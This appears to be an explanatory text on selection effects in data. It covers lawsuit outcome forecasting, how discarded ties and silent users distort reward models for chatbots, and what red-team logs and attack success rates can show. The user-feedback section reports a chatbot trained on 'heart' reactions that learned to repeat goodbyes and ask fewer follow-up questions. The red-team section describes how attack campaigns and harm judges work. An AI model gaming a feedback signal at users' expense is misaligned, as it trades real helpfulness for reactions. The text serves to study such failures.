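They had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about every document, such as who the parties were, what they wanted and whether a motion was pending. It also wrote a short summary. A second program found the earlier cases with the most similar records and noted how often the plaintiff had won. These details and the past results of the judge and the law firms gave 98 inputs for a set of decision trees, which estimated the chances of each outcome.

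Three rules kept later information out:

- The model never saw the document that recorded the outcome, or anything filed on or after that date.
- Comparisons with other cases, and the records of judges and law firms, used only cases that had ended before the new one began.
- The researchers trained the model on the 80% of cases that began earliest and tested it on the 20% that began latest.

The most likely outcome in the forecast was correct for 61% of the test documents, compared with 45% for always guessing settlement. These figures count documents, so a case with ten documents counts ten times. Long cases tend to be harder to predict, so accuracy averaged over cases may be somewhat higher.

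The model was much more reliable when it was confident. When it put the chance of a plaintiff win above 90%, it was right 97% of the time, and when it was equally confident of a loss, it was right 95% of the time. Only about one document in twenty produced such a confident forecast. When the forecast probability was in the middle of the range, the model was right about half the time. It also predicted too few plaintiff wins. Those predictions were right 77% of the time, but they covered only 40% of the documents from cases that plaintiffs won.

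The 95% figure should be read with caution because some of the recorded losses are probably private settlements. A plaintiff given a confident forecast of "loss" might have the kind of case that usually ends with a quiet payment. The study also left out cases that were still pending or had no clear final outcome on file. If those cases are harder than average, the 61% figure is too high for lawsuits in general.

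The model mostly learned to compare cases. Its five most influential inputs were all plaintiff win rates in similar earlier cases. Selection affects these inputs too, because a low win rate may mean that the earlier plaintiffs lost or that they settled. The identities of the judge and the lawyers added little once the model had the other inputs. A simpler model using only basic facts, such as the court, the type of case and the types of party, was already right 58% of the time.

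Some of what the model learned was also specific to particular states. When the researchers trained it on one group of states and tested it on another, its accuracy fell to 54%.

### Hard cases and the settlement peak

To compare easy and hard cases, Lera and colleagues measured the uncertainty of each forecast by its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the forecast chances of the three outcomes. H is 0 when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, about 1.10, when all three are equally likely. For chances of 70%, 20% and 10%, H is about 0.80.

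Average entropy rose from about 0.77 for documents filed early in a case to 0.88 for those filed late, but it hardly changed among cases that ended with the same number of documents. Selection caused the rise, because easy cases ended early and the ones that remained had been hard to predict from their first filing. A model trained only on cases that reached a late stage would therefore learn from unusually hard ones.

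The outcome of a hard case also didn't become clearer as its record grew. The parties may still have learned a lot, because much of what they know never reaches the court's files.

Cases settled most often at intermediate uncertainty. Settled cases accounted for about a quarter of the most predictable documents, more than half of those with low to intermediate uncertainty, and about a third of the least predictable.

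The low settlement rate among predictable cases seems to contradict Priest and Klein's model, which implies that clear cases settle. Lera and colleagues suggest that many clear cases are never really contested. A defendant who is sure to lose may not respond at all, and a judge may quickly dismiss a hopeless claim, whereas bargaining models assume that both sides are prepared to litigate.

The researchers caution that part of the peak follows from how they measured uncertainty. If a well-calibrated model gives a win, a loss and a settlement a one-third chance each, about a third of those cases will settle, whatever the parties' reasons. Most of the model's near-certain forecasts are for a win or a loss, so few of those cases will settle. The researchers propose measuring only the uncertainty between winning and losing, which would remove this effect.

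The choice of cases can reverse a finding about which types of dispute are more uncertain. Waldfogel inferred from trial and win rates that outcomes were more uncertain in tort cases, which include most injury claims, than in contract or property cases. Lera and colleagues found tort cases the most predictable of all. Both results could be correct because the studies measured different things. Waldfogel estimated the parties' uncertainty in cases that reached trial, while Lera and colleagues measured how well the public record predicts the outcome of any filed case.

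### Using forecasts to test selection

Researchers can also use calibrated forecasts as a measuring tool. According to Lera and colleagues, Stiglitz's 2026 paper *The Predictable Court* uses forecasts of US Supreme Court decisions to compare areas of law and to test the selection hypothesis.

If only close cases reach court, a good forecaster should usually give each side a chance near 50%. Many correct forecasts near 0% or 100% would show that clear cases also reach court. Such forecasts are more informative than the overall win rate, which would be 50% whether every case was evenly balanced or half were certain wins and half certain losses.

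A forecast near 50% is harder to interpret, because the case may be close or the model may lack important information. Lera and colleagues therefore treat their share of near-certain forecasts as a lower bound on the share of easy cases. The Supreme Court also chooses most of its cases from thousands of petitions, so evidence of selection there would partly reflect the justices' choices and might do little to explain why ordinary disputes fail to settle.

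### How forecasts could change the record

Legal research companies already sell tools that estimate how a judge will rule. If litigants act on these forecasts, the tools could change which disputes produce the next set of rulings. So far this is mainly an argument. Lera and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that lawyers' predictions were poorly calibrated and that litigants who turned down a settlement often did worse at trial. Those findings suggest that better forecasts could help. But Lera and colleagues didn't give their forecasts to any litigants, so their study can't show whether forecasts would change people's decisions to file or settle.

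They argue that a forecast available to both sides would bring the sides' expectations closer together and lead to earlier settlements. In the earlier example of Priest and Klein's model, the parties go to trial if their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning are more than 20 percentage points apart. Suppose the plaintiff's estimate is 70% and the defendant's is 40%. If both see a forecast of 50% and move halfway towards it, their estimates become 60% and 45%, which are only 15 points apart, so the case can settle.

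A forecast that only one side has could do the opposite. In the earlier screening example, if neither side could tell strong claims from weak ones, both would expect the plaintiff to win half the time, and every claim would settle. If the insurer then buys a tool that can tell them apart, it settles the strong claims and takes the weak ones to trial. Because of the tool, the record of decided cases now consists of weak claims, even though the accidents and the law haven't changed. If the plaintiff gets the same tool, every claim settles again.

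It is plausible that only one side of a dispute would use these forecasts. Freilich points out that the parties to a lawsuit exchange many documents they never file with the court, so firms that litigate often can build private collections. Lera and colleagues make a related argument about state courts, where companies that file large numbers of routine claims often face people without lawyers. Forecasts may be most accurate in those cases, which would strengthen the side that already has the advantage.

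Forecasts may have little effect on whether hard cases settle. Adding information about the facts, the judge and the lawyers improved the model's forecasts for fairly clear cases, but not for the hardest ones. A good forecast would also make little difference in a clear case where the defendant was never going to respond. Forecasts may therefore have the largest effect on contested cases of moderate difficulty. If more of those settle, future models will learn from a set of decisions with a larger share of defaults and very hard disputes.

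Forecasts could also affect whether people sue at all. Lera and colleagues suggest that investors who fund lawsuits in return for a share of the winnings might charge less if they could judge claims more accurately, so more people with sound claims could afford to sue. But lawyers who rely on the same forecast may all turn away a new kind of claim because the most similar earlier claims failed, and then no court will decide whether the new kind is different.

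## What do preference data and user feedback leave out?

Nobody can write down a formula for a good chatbot answer, so developers ask people to compare answers. An annotator or a user sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a score, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. The preference data is filtered in two ways, because developers discard some of the comparisons they collect and most users never say what they thought of an answer.

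### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a strength p, which is a positive number, and the chance that people prefer response i to response j is:

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

If response A has strength 2 and response B has strength 1, people prefer A two-thirds of the time, so the odds are 2. A reward model works with scores, which are the logarithms of the strengths:

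P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

The gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds, which is 0.69 for A and B. Adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the gaps.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how developers fit the scores. They take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and response into one number. For each comparison, the training penalty is:

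loss = −log P(chosen response beats rejected response)

Suppose two-thirds of annotators prefer A to B. If the reward model scores A and B equally, the average loss is 0.693. Scoring A higher by 0.69 lowers the loss to 0.637, the minimum. Scoring A higher by 3 raises it to 1.049, because the model then gives almost no chance to the choice that a third of annotators made. Training therefore moves the gap between the scores towards the value that matches the odds in the recorded choices, so a filter that changes those odds also changes the scores.

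### Which comparisons developers keep

The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't account for ties. The simplest solution is to delete them, and some developers delete weak preferences too. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers how strongly they preferred one response to another. The researchers kept only comparisons with a preference stronger than the weakest option on the scale, and weighted these equally. Their dataset has about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the worse one.

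Commercial developers' current practices are harder to find out. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documents for six families of models, up to GPT-5, Claude 4, Llama 4 and Qwen 3. The documents mostly explain how annotators made comparisons, but give few details of how developers chose the prompts or filtered the results. Outsiders therefore usually can't tell how many close comparisons are missing from a reward model's training data.

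According to Lambert, the most common practice is to reduce graded judgments to a chosen and a rejected response. For Llama 2, Meta tried using the strength of each preference, with stronger preferences requiring a larger gap between the two responses' scores. It dropped this from Llama 3 after the benefit shrank.

Some public datasets do keep draws. In an arena, users put a question to two anonymous chatbots, then pick the better response or declare a draw. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three arena datasets in which 30% to 40% of the comparisons were draws. But researchers may delete the draws later. Lee (2026) dropped them from the main analysis of several datasets in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* One of those datasets, a collection of coding comparisons, also let users answer "both bad", and Lee dropped those answers too. A reward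 model trained only on the remaining comparisons would have no direct evidence that both programs had failed.

Filtering preference data this way can make people look more certain than they are. Selection has the opposite effect in Priest and Klein's model. Clear disputes settle and close ones reach court, so trials can make disputes look more evenly balanced than they are.

Some close comparisons remain even after filtering. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) cites an experiment that trained ten reward models on the dataset from Bai and colleagues. In one comparison, a user wanted help with an outdoor running routine. One response asked what kind of running interested the user, and the other asked what kind of program the user wanted. The average gap between the two responses' scores was 0.003. An annotator can report a clear preference between two responses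 even if annotators as a group would split evenly.

### When dropping ties changes the scores

Whether deleting ties biases the scores depends on how the ties arise. In a model that Roger Davidson proposed in 1970, wins for i, wins for j and ties occur in the proportions:

pᵢ : pⱼ : ν√(pᵢpⱼ)

A larger ν means more ties. For strengths of 2 and 1 and a ν of 0.91, A wins 46.7% of comparisons, B wins 23.3% and 30% are ties. A still wins twice as often as B, so if the developer deletes the ties, the remaining comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Deleting them loses data but doesn't bias the scores.

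P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper had proposed a different model in 1967:

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + θpⱼ)

Here θ is at least 1, and a larger value again means more ties. With strengths of 2 and 1 and a θ of 2, A wins 50% of comparisons, B wins 20%, and the other 30% are ties. Deleting the ties leaves odds of 2.5 to 1 for A, so the reward model learns a gap of 0.92 instead of 0.69.

We can understand this result by imagining that annotators perceive the difference in quality with some random error and report a tie when it seems too small to matter. Two-thirds lean towards A and one-third towards B. Because A is better, those who lean towards B tend to do so only slightly. About 75% of those leaning towards A report a preference, compared with 60% of those leaning towards B. The selection ratio from the odds identity is therefore 0.75/0.60, or 1.25, which raises the odds from 2 to 2.5.

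In this model, a stricter filter exaggerates the gap further. If the developer also deletes weak preferences, making θ effectively 4, 33% of comparisons remain as wins for A and 11% as wins for B, and the odds rise to 3. The odds can't exceed 4, the square of the true odds, so the gap between the scores can at most double.

Forcing annotators to choose can have the opposite effect. Liu and colleagues assume that people who see no difference choose at random. In the Rao-Kupper example, the 30% of ties would then split evenly, giving A 65% of the choices and B 35%, or odds of 1.86. Liu and colleagues prove that forced choices always shrink the gap under these assumptions.

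| What the developer does with ties | Odds for A, Rao-Kupper model | Odds for A, Davidson model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes them | 2.5 | 2 |
| Forces a choice, which annotators make at random | 1.86 | 1.61 |
| Keeps them and fits the correct tie model | 2 | 2 |

The result for forced choices assumes that annotators choose at random. If they followed their slight leanings instead, A would get two-thirds of the choices in the Rao-Kupper example and the odds would be correct. Liu and colleagues had too little human data with ties to test their method, so they used language models to label the ties.

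A developer who has deleted the ties will struggle to tell whether the Bradley-Terry or the Rao-Kupper model is right. If A beats B and B beats C, each at odds of 2.5 to 1, then under Bradley-Terry A should beat C at odds of 6.25 to 1, or 86.2% of the time. Under Rao-Kupper with a θ of 2, A should beat C 85.7% of the time. Detecting such a small difference would take tens of thousands of comparisons.

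An exaggerated gap can change how far training moves the chatbot, even though it doesn't change which of two responses scores higher. Developers usually combine the reward with a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting away from the original model. Ideal training then multiplies the probability of A relative to B by exp(gap/β). With a β of 0.5, the correct gap multiplies this ratio by 4, while the exaggerated gap multiplies it by 6.25. A developer could offset a uniform exaggeration by raising β, but this wouldn't work if some kinds of prompt produced more ties than others, because the exaggeration would then vary between them.

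Developers can also train on ties. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a chatbot on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adds both tie models to this method. A comparison with a winner widens the gap between the two responses' implied scores, and a tie narrows it.

### Do ties show that two responses are equal?

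Under both tie models, ties are most common between responses of similar strength. Lee found this pattern among pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive comparisons in the public Chatbot Arena. The typical pair tied 11.4% of the time, but the rate was 21.1% for pairs in which neither chatbot won more than 60% of the decisive comparisons. Across all the pairs, the correlation between the tie rate and the winner's margin was −0.575.

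Deleting ties removes more of the evidence about close pairs than about other pairs, which makes close pairs look less close. A pair's margin is the winner's share of comparisons minus one-half. Lee found that the margin among the closest tenth of pairs was at most 0.133 when ties were deleted, but at most 0.105 when each tie counted as half a win for both sides. To have a 90% chance of detecting the difference within a pair, a researcher would need 186 comparisons at a margin of 0.133 and 300 at a margin of 0.105.

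Tang and colleagues, by contrast, found that ignoring draws when updating chatbot ratings improved predictions of later results by about 1% to 3% in relative terms, even though those results included draws. Arena rating systems normally treat a draw as a sign that two chatbots are equally good, so they move the two ratings closer together. Ignoring draws raised the accuracy of the Elo system, which comes from chess, from 43.9% to 45.0% on a dataset of search questions, for example. Leaving out the same number of comparisons at random made almost no difference.

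Whether two chatbots drew seemed to depend more on the kind of question than on their ratings. GPT-4.1 scored 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely than usual on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. Chatbots with similar ratings drew about as often as chatbots with fairly different ratings. Draws were slightly less common only in the 10% of comparisons with the largest rating differences.

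Both findings can be right. Lee calculated a tie rate for each pair of chatbots, which averages out the differences between questions, while Tang and colleagues looked at individual comparisons. The datasets also differed, and ties were much more common in those that Tang and colleagues studied.

The second finding doesn't justify deleting ties from a reward model's training data, because a reward model scores responses, while an arena rates chatbots. If two chatbots both answer that Paris is the capital of France, the tie is little help in judging which chatbot is better, but it correctly records that the two responses are equally good.

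Deleting such ties can mislead a developer even under Davidson's model. Suppose 100 people compare a long and a short answer to an easy factual question. Eighty have no preference, 12 prefer the long answer and 8 prefer the short one. On a creative-writing prompt, 60 out of 100 prefer the long answer and 40 prefer the short one. Without the ties, the long answer wins 60% of the comparisons on both prompts, so the reward model gives it the same advantage, although 80% of people had no preference between the factual answers.

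### Disagreement between annotators

Annotators can also disagree when each has a clear preference. Bai and colleagues selected crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their writing, on the theory that good writers would also judge responses well. They didn't remove workers for disagreeing with others. At one stage, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data.

When the researchers later compared the crowdworkers' choices with their own, the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. If both groups had the same tastes and every comparison was equally difficult, that rate would mean each person picked the more popular response about 75% of the time. This much disagreement remained even though the dataset already excluded weak preferences. That filter also couldn't remove confident mistakes. For example, crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken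 web links.

Some projects collect several judgments on each comparison. Suppose a developer asks three people and keeps the comparison only if they all agree. If 70% of people prefer A, all three will choose A 34.3% of the time and B 2.7% of the time. The developer discards the other 63% of such comparisons, and A wins 93% of those that remain. The odds in favor of A rise from 2.3 to 12.7, the original figure cubed, so the gap between the scores triples.

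| Share of people who prefer A | Share of comparisons kept | A's share of those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 60% | 28% | 77% |
| 70% | 37% | 93% |
| 90% | 73% | 99.9% |

A majority vote among the three would keep every comparison but still raise A's share from 70% to 78%. The developer would have to keep all three individual choices to preserve the disagreement.

With only one judgment per comparison, it is hard to tell an error from a minority view. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a limit on how well any method can detect reversed choices. Suppose a recorded choice is equally likely to be correct or reversed. Even someone who knew the true gap between the scores would misclassify it with a probability of at least:

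1 / (1 + exp(|gap|))

If three-quarters of people prefer A, the gap is 1.10 and the error rate is at least 25%.

One method gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. Choices that match the model's own ranking get full weight, those that conflict with it get less, and those that conflict most strongly can be reversed. The trained chatbot's win rate didn't fall as the share of deliberately reversed choices in the training data rose from 10% to 30%. But if a quarter of users want shorter answers, their choices can look just like errors, and reducing their weight or reversing them could remove a real preference from the record.

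### Users who never react

Developers pay annotators to answer, but users can ignore a request for feedback. Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a response to add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. They trained a reward model on a million examples, labelling a response 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't.

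The researchers raised the share of hearts in the training data to 10% so that the model had enough of them to learn from. This alone need not affect the ranking. If they sampled at random within each label, the selection ratio is about 111 for every kind of response, and dividing the predicted odds of a heart by 111 gives the true odds.

The 0 label is a bigger problem. It covers users who disliked the response, users who didn't care and users who liked it but didn't react. If only satisfied users add hearts, then:

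P(heart) = P(satisfied) × P(heart | satisfied)

Suppose factual answers satisfy 80% of users and friendly goodbyes satisfy 60%. If 1 in 2,000 satisfied users adds a heart to a factual answer and 1 in 200 adds one to a goodbye, factual answers will receive hearts 0.04% of the time and goodbyes 0.3%. The reward model will learn to prefer the goodbyes.

Something similar happened at Meta. Users often added hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The researchers trained two new versions of the chatbot using a reward model for hearts and separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They gave the heart model a different weight in each version.

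| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye over and over when a user's message was unclear. Both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

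The heart model nonetheless predicted reactions very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. But this is not direct evidence about the users who didn't react. The best evidence that hearts reflect satisfaction is that users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to return the following week. Han and colleagues adjusted for some differences in how much people used the chatbot, but people who give hearts may also be more enthusiastic to begin with.

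Users also reveal what they think in their next message. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 of these follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A language model classified 82% of them as giving no explicit verdict on the previous response, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. The form of feedback can therefore determine what kind of opinion gets recorded, since hearts record only praise and explicit verdicts in follow-up messages are nearly all negative.

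Based on these messages alone, the share of satisfied users in the sample could be anywhere from 1%, if every user who gave no verdict was dissatisfied, to 83%, if they were all satisfied.

The Meta researchers labelled every unclear case as negative, but Peng and colleagues looked for signs of satisfaction. They counted a relevant follow-up question as mildly positive. They also relabelled about 12,300 unclear cases as positive because the user had responded well to a similar exchange nearby in the conversation. They deleted the remaining unclear cases, which left about 186,000 examples. Deleting these cases avoids treating silence as dislike, but it leaves out many of the responses that users accepted without comment.

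Some of the complaints were misleading, because users often objected when a chatbot correctly refused a harmful request. The researchers found and corrected 572 such cases, about 0.3% of the final dataset. Without this correction, the reward model's accuracy on a test of preferring proper refusals fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Its accuracy on harmless requests rose from 72.0% to 97.0%, because it had become biased against refusals in general. Han and colleagues saw the same bias in their heart model. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety model to counter it.

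A record with these gaps can still be useful. On a hard test of whether reward models prefer correct answers to stylish ones, the larger model from Peng and colleagues scored 69.7%, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On another standard test, it did worse than most of those eight. They also found that, for the same amount of data, feedback from ten times as many users produced a better model, so more messages from the same few people are a poor substitute for feedback from more people.

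### Estimating what silence means

A record of hearts or copied answers contains positive examples and unlabelled ones, but no definite negatives. Statisticians call the general problem learning from positive and unlabelled examples. It is easiest when the same share c of satisfied users reacts to every kind of response:

P(reaction | x) = c × P(satisfied | x)

A model that treats silence as dislike will then underestimate satisfaction rates but still rank the responses correctly. If c varies, as it does between factual answers and goodbyes in the earlier example, the ranking can be wrong too.

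In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose ImplicitRM, a method that lets c vary. Their main example is a user who may copy a response. They assume the user copies it only if they are both satisfied with it and inclined to copy that kind of response. Each condition can be met or not, which gives four groups.

| | Inclined to copy | Not inclined to copy |
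|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Positive and active: copies the response | Positive and passive: no copy |
| Dissatisfied | Negative and active: no copy | Negative and passive: no copy |

Only the first group leaves a trace. If a user doesn't copy a response, the record doesn't show which of the other three groups they belong to, so ImplicitRM estimates the probability of each. It trains one estimator for the chance s that a user is satisfied and another for the chance t that they are inclined to copy. By Bayes' rule:

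P(satisfied | no copy) = s(1 − t) / (1 − st)

Suppose users like 60% of responses of each kind and never copy one they dislike. If they copy 80% of the factual answers they like, an answer they didn't copy has only a 23% chance of being one they liked. If they copy just 2% of the casual replies they like, that chance is still almost 60%. Not copying is therefore strong evidence of dislike for factual answers but almost no evidence for casual conversation.

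ImplicitRM uses these probabilities as partial labels. If w is the estimated probability that the user was satisfied, the penalty for each response is:

loss = −w log s − (1 − w) log(1 − s)

A copied response has a w of 1. For an uncopied response, w is the probability given by Bayes' rule, whereas a method that treats silence as dislike would set w to 0. The estimator for t has a matching penalty. Training alternates between calculating the group probabilities and updating both estimators.

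Wang and colleagues prove that, on average, this objective equals the one they could calculate if they knew who was satisfied. But the proof requires the estimated group probabilities to be correct, and the record alone can't guarantee that, because it shows only how often people copy, which is s × t. A copying rate of 12% could mean that 60% of users were satisfied and 20% of those copied, that 20% were satisfied and 60% of those copied, or that everyone was satisfied and 12% copied. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs a further assumption about what makes people satisfied and what makes them copy.

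The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets with known ratings. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat silence as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best competing method on each dataset | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

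ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, although a competing method had a smaller average error on two of them. Removing either of its two main parts, the allowance for silent satisfaction or the estimate of who was inclined to copy, lowered R² on PKU-SafeRLHF to between 0.65 and 0.68.

The researchers also used the reward models to train chatbots to avoid harmful answers. On one safety test, a chatbot scored 0.93 with ImplicitRM, 0.91 with the best competing method, and 0.84 with a reward model trained with silence counted as dislike.

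The researchers simulated all of the missing feedback in these experiments. They started with complete ratings, gave each response a chance of feedback that depended on its true rating, and then hid the ratings of responses that received none. This let them check the predictions against the true ratings, which they couldn't have done with ordinary user logs. But real users may stay silent for reasons that the simulation left out. The method also assumes that users approve of every response they copy, so it makes no allowance for accidental clicks.

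The simulated feedback was also far more plentiful than Meta's hearts. The researchers varied the share of satisfied users who reacted, from 10% to 90%. If half of Meta's chatbot messages satisfied their users, only about 0.2% of those users added a heart, one-fiftieth of the lowest rate in the experiments. ImplicitRM's advantage over treating silence as dislike was greatest at 10%, but every method became less accurate as feedback grew scarcer.

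## What can red-team logs tell a model or its developer?

Red-team testers write prompts to make a chatbot fail, whereas most people write them to get an answer, so a red-team log is selective before anyone judges a response. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy.

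### How a log is made

The developer usually chooses the first targets. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that staff set priorities using early test results, expected uses and areas that have already caused problems. Developers let testers explore freely in some campaigns and fix the topics in advance in others. Testers then document their "findings", usually in a set format that includes the prompt, the response, a category and a level of risk but has no obvious place for attempts that found nothing.

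Anthropic's 2022 log is more complete because it includes unsuccessful attempts. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attempts by 324 US crowdworkers. The workers chose their own topics, with a short list of examples to start from. The researchers asked for four turns of conversation but let workers stop earlier or later. At each turn, workers saw two responses and picked the more harmful one, so the log also contains preference data. At the end, they rated their own success, and they reported succeeding about 35% of the time.

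Even this log covers attacks unevenly. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attempts. Anthropic paid most workers per set of five conversations, and some saved time by reusing one template with a few words changed. The researchers found no attacks involving computer code, although the models had learned to write it. They also knew from their own informal testing of a successful type of attack that doesn't appear in the log.

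Managers can also decide when testing stops. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 people involved in red teaming in China. One tester recalled that angry leaders had ordered a halt to the attacks because they wanted the defending team to win. One anecdote can't show how common this is, but a log that ends for this reason will understate the system's weaknesses.

A team that reuses another team's dataset can inherit its gaps. Of the 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), ten had reused existing datasets, most of which consist of English prompts.

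Someone also has to decide which attempts succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers judge 1,000 of the conversations. The kappa score for agreement among the reviewers and the original tester was only 0.49, even with the ratings reduced to success or failure. Most researchers now leave this judgment to software. For *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then ran eight automated judges on the same 1,040 responses, and the success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge.

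### Training on a log and estimating a failure rate

A developer can use a log to train a safety classifier, which flags harmful requests or responses, or to train the chatbot to refuse. Attacks are far more common in the log than in ordinary use, but this doesn't matter much for training. As in a case-control study, a model can still learn to rank requests by risk, provided the log contains the kinds of attack it will receive and harmless requests that resemble them.

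Estimating how often the system fails in ordinary use is harder. The developer needs to know how many attempts the testers made and how those attempts compare with what users do. Suppose a general-purpose assistant has given bad advice about medicines before, so its testers concentrate on medicines. They make 200 attempts.

| Area | Share of ordinary use | Attempts | Failures | Failures per attempt |
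|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 2% | 150 | 45 | 30% |
| Personal data | 8% | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Home repairs | 30% | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Schoolwork | 60% | 0 | 0 | Unknown |

If the testers write down only their successes, the log contains only the system's 49 failures, which could come from 60 attempts or 60,000. In terms of the odds identity, unsuccessful attempts have no chance of being recorded, so the recorded failure rate is 100% however safe the system is. Comparing areas by their number of failures is also misleading, because medicines account for 11 times as many failures as personal data but only three times as many per attempt.

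With all 200 attempts on file, the failure rate is 24.5%. That rate reflects the testers' mix of attempts, three-quarters of which were about medicines. Weighting each tested area by its share of ordinary use gives 0.02 × 30% + 0.08 × 10% + 0.30 × 0%, or 1.4%, before counting failures on schoolwork. Nobody tested schoolwork, which makes up the other 60% of use, so the total could be anywhere from 1.4% to 61.4%.

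Even that range holds only if the other three measured rates are accurate. There were no failures in ten home-repair attempts, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. People who want to know about a medicine will probably trigger fewer failures than testers who are trying to cause them.

Published results often lack the numbers for this kind of calculation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed nine disclosures by AI developers and found only one result that gave both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. A precise count can also have the wrong unit. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 listed four failures among 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users would want to know the rate per response, because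 responses are what they receive.

### When can attack success rates be compared?

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. Developers and researchers use it to argue that one system is safer than another, or that one attack method works better. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that many of these comparisons don't support the conclusions drawn from them, and they set two conditions for a meaningful comparison.

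One condition is that the two rates measure comparable things. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. This comparison unfairly favors the new treatment, no matter how many patients take part.

They found a similar mismatch in a published comparison of two attack methods, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The comparison used 392 responses to each request for the first method, scoring the one that looked most harmful, but only one response to each request for the second. If each response independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

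The other condition is that each rate measures what it is supposed to measure. One set of supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering it doesn't make a system unsafe, but the answer still counts as a successful attack.

Judges make mistakes too, and their mistakes can differ between systems. If α is the true success rate, the rate that researchers should expect to measure is:

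measured rate = α × P(judge reports harm | harm) + (1 − α) × P(judge reports harm | no harm)

Suppose attacks on two systems both succeed 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. On the first system, the judge flags 76% of harmful responses and 16% of harmless ones, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it flags 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different errors on it. This can happen even when both systems are tested with the same prompts and the same judge.

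Wan and colleagues found such a reversal. One of the researchers labelled responses from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and found similar success rates, 4.2% and 5.0%. OpenAI's moderation tool put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, while a classifier from the HarmBench test suite put them at 4.4% and 1.9%. The moderation tool had flagged many of Llama 3's refusals, mostly because they mentioned weapons. The HarmBench classifier had missed many of Llama 3's fake news stories and reviews. The HarmBench gap could be due to chance once the number of comparisons is taken into account, and another person might have labelled some responses differently. Still, a developer could reasonably have chosen either tool, and that choice would have changed which model looked safer.

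### What a test without failures shows

Sometimes a developer runs a fixed set of prompts and finds no failures. Kaur calculates how much this should change anyone's mind, using a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. The two hypotheses here are that the system fails at a rate p or at half that rate. For n independent prompts without a failure:

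likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

The new odds in favour of the higher rate are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. The table applies the formula to 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public test set, for someone who at first thinks the two rates are equally likely.

| Rates compared | Chance of no failures at the higher rate | Chance at the lower rate | Likelihood ratio | New probability of the higher rate |
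|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 0.97 | 49% |

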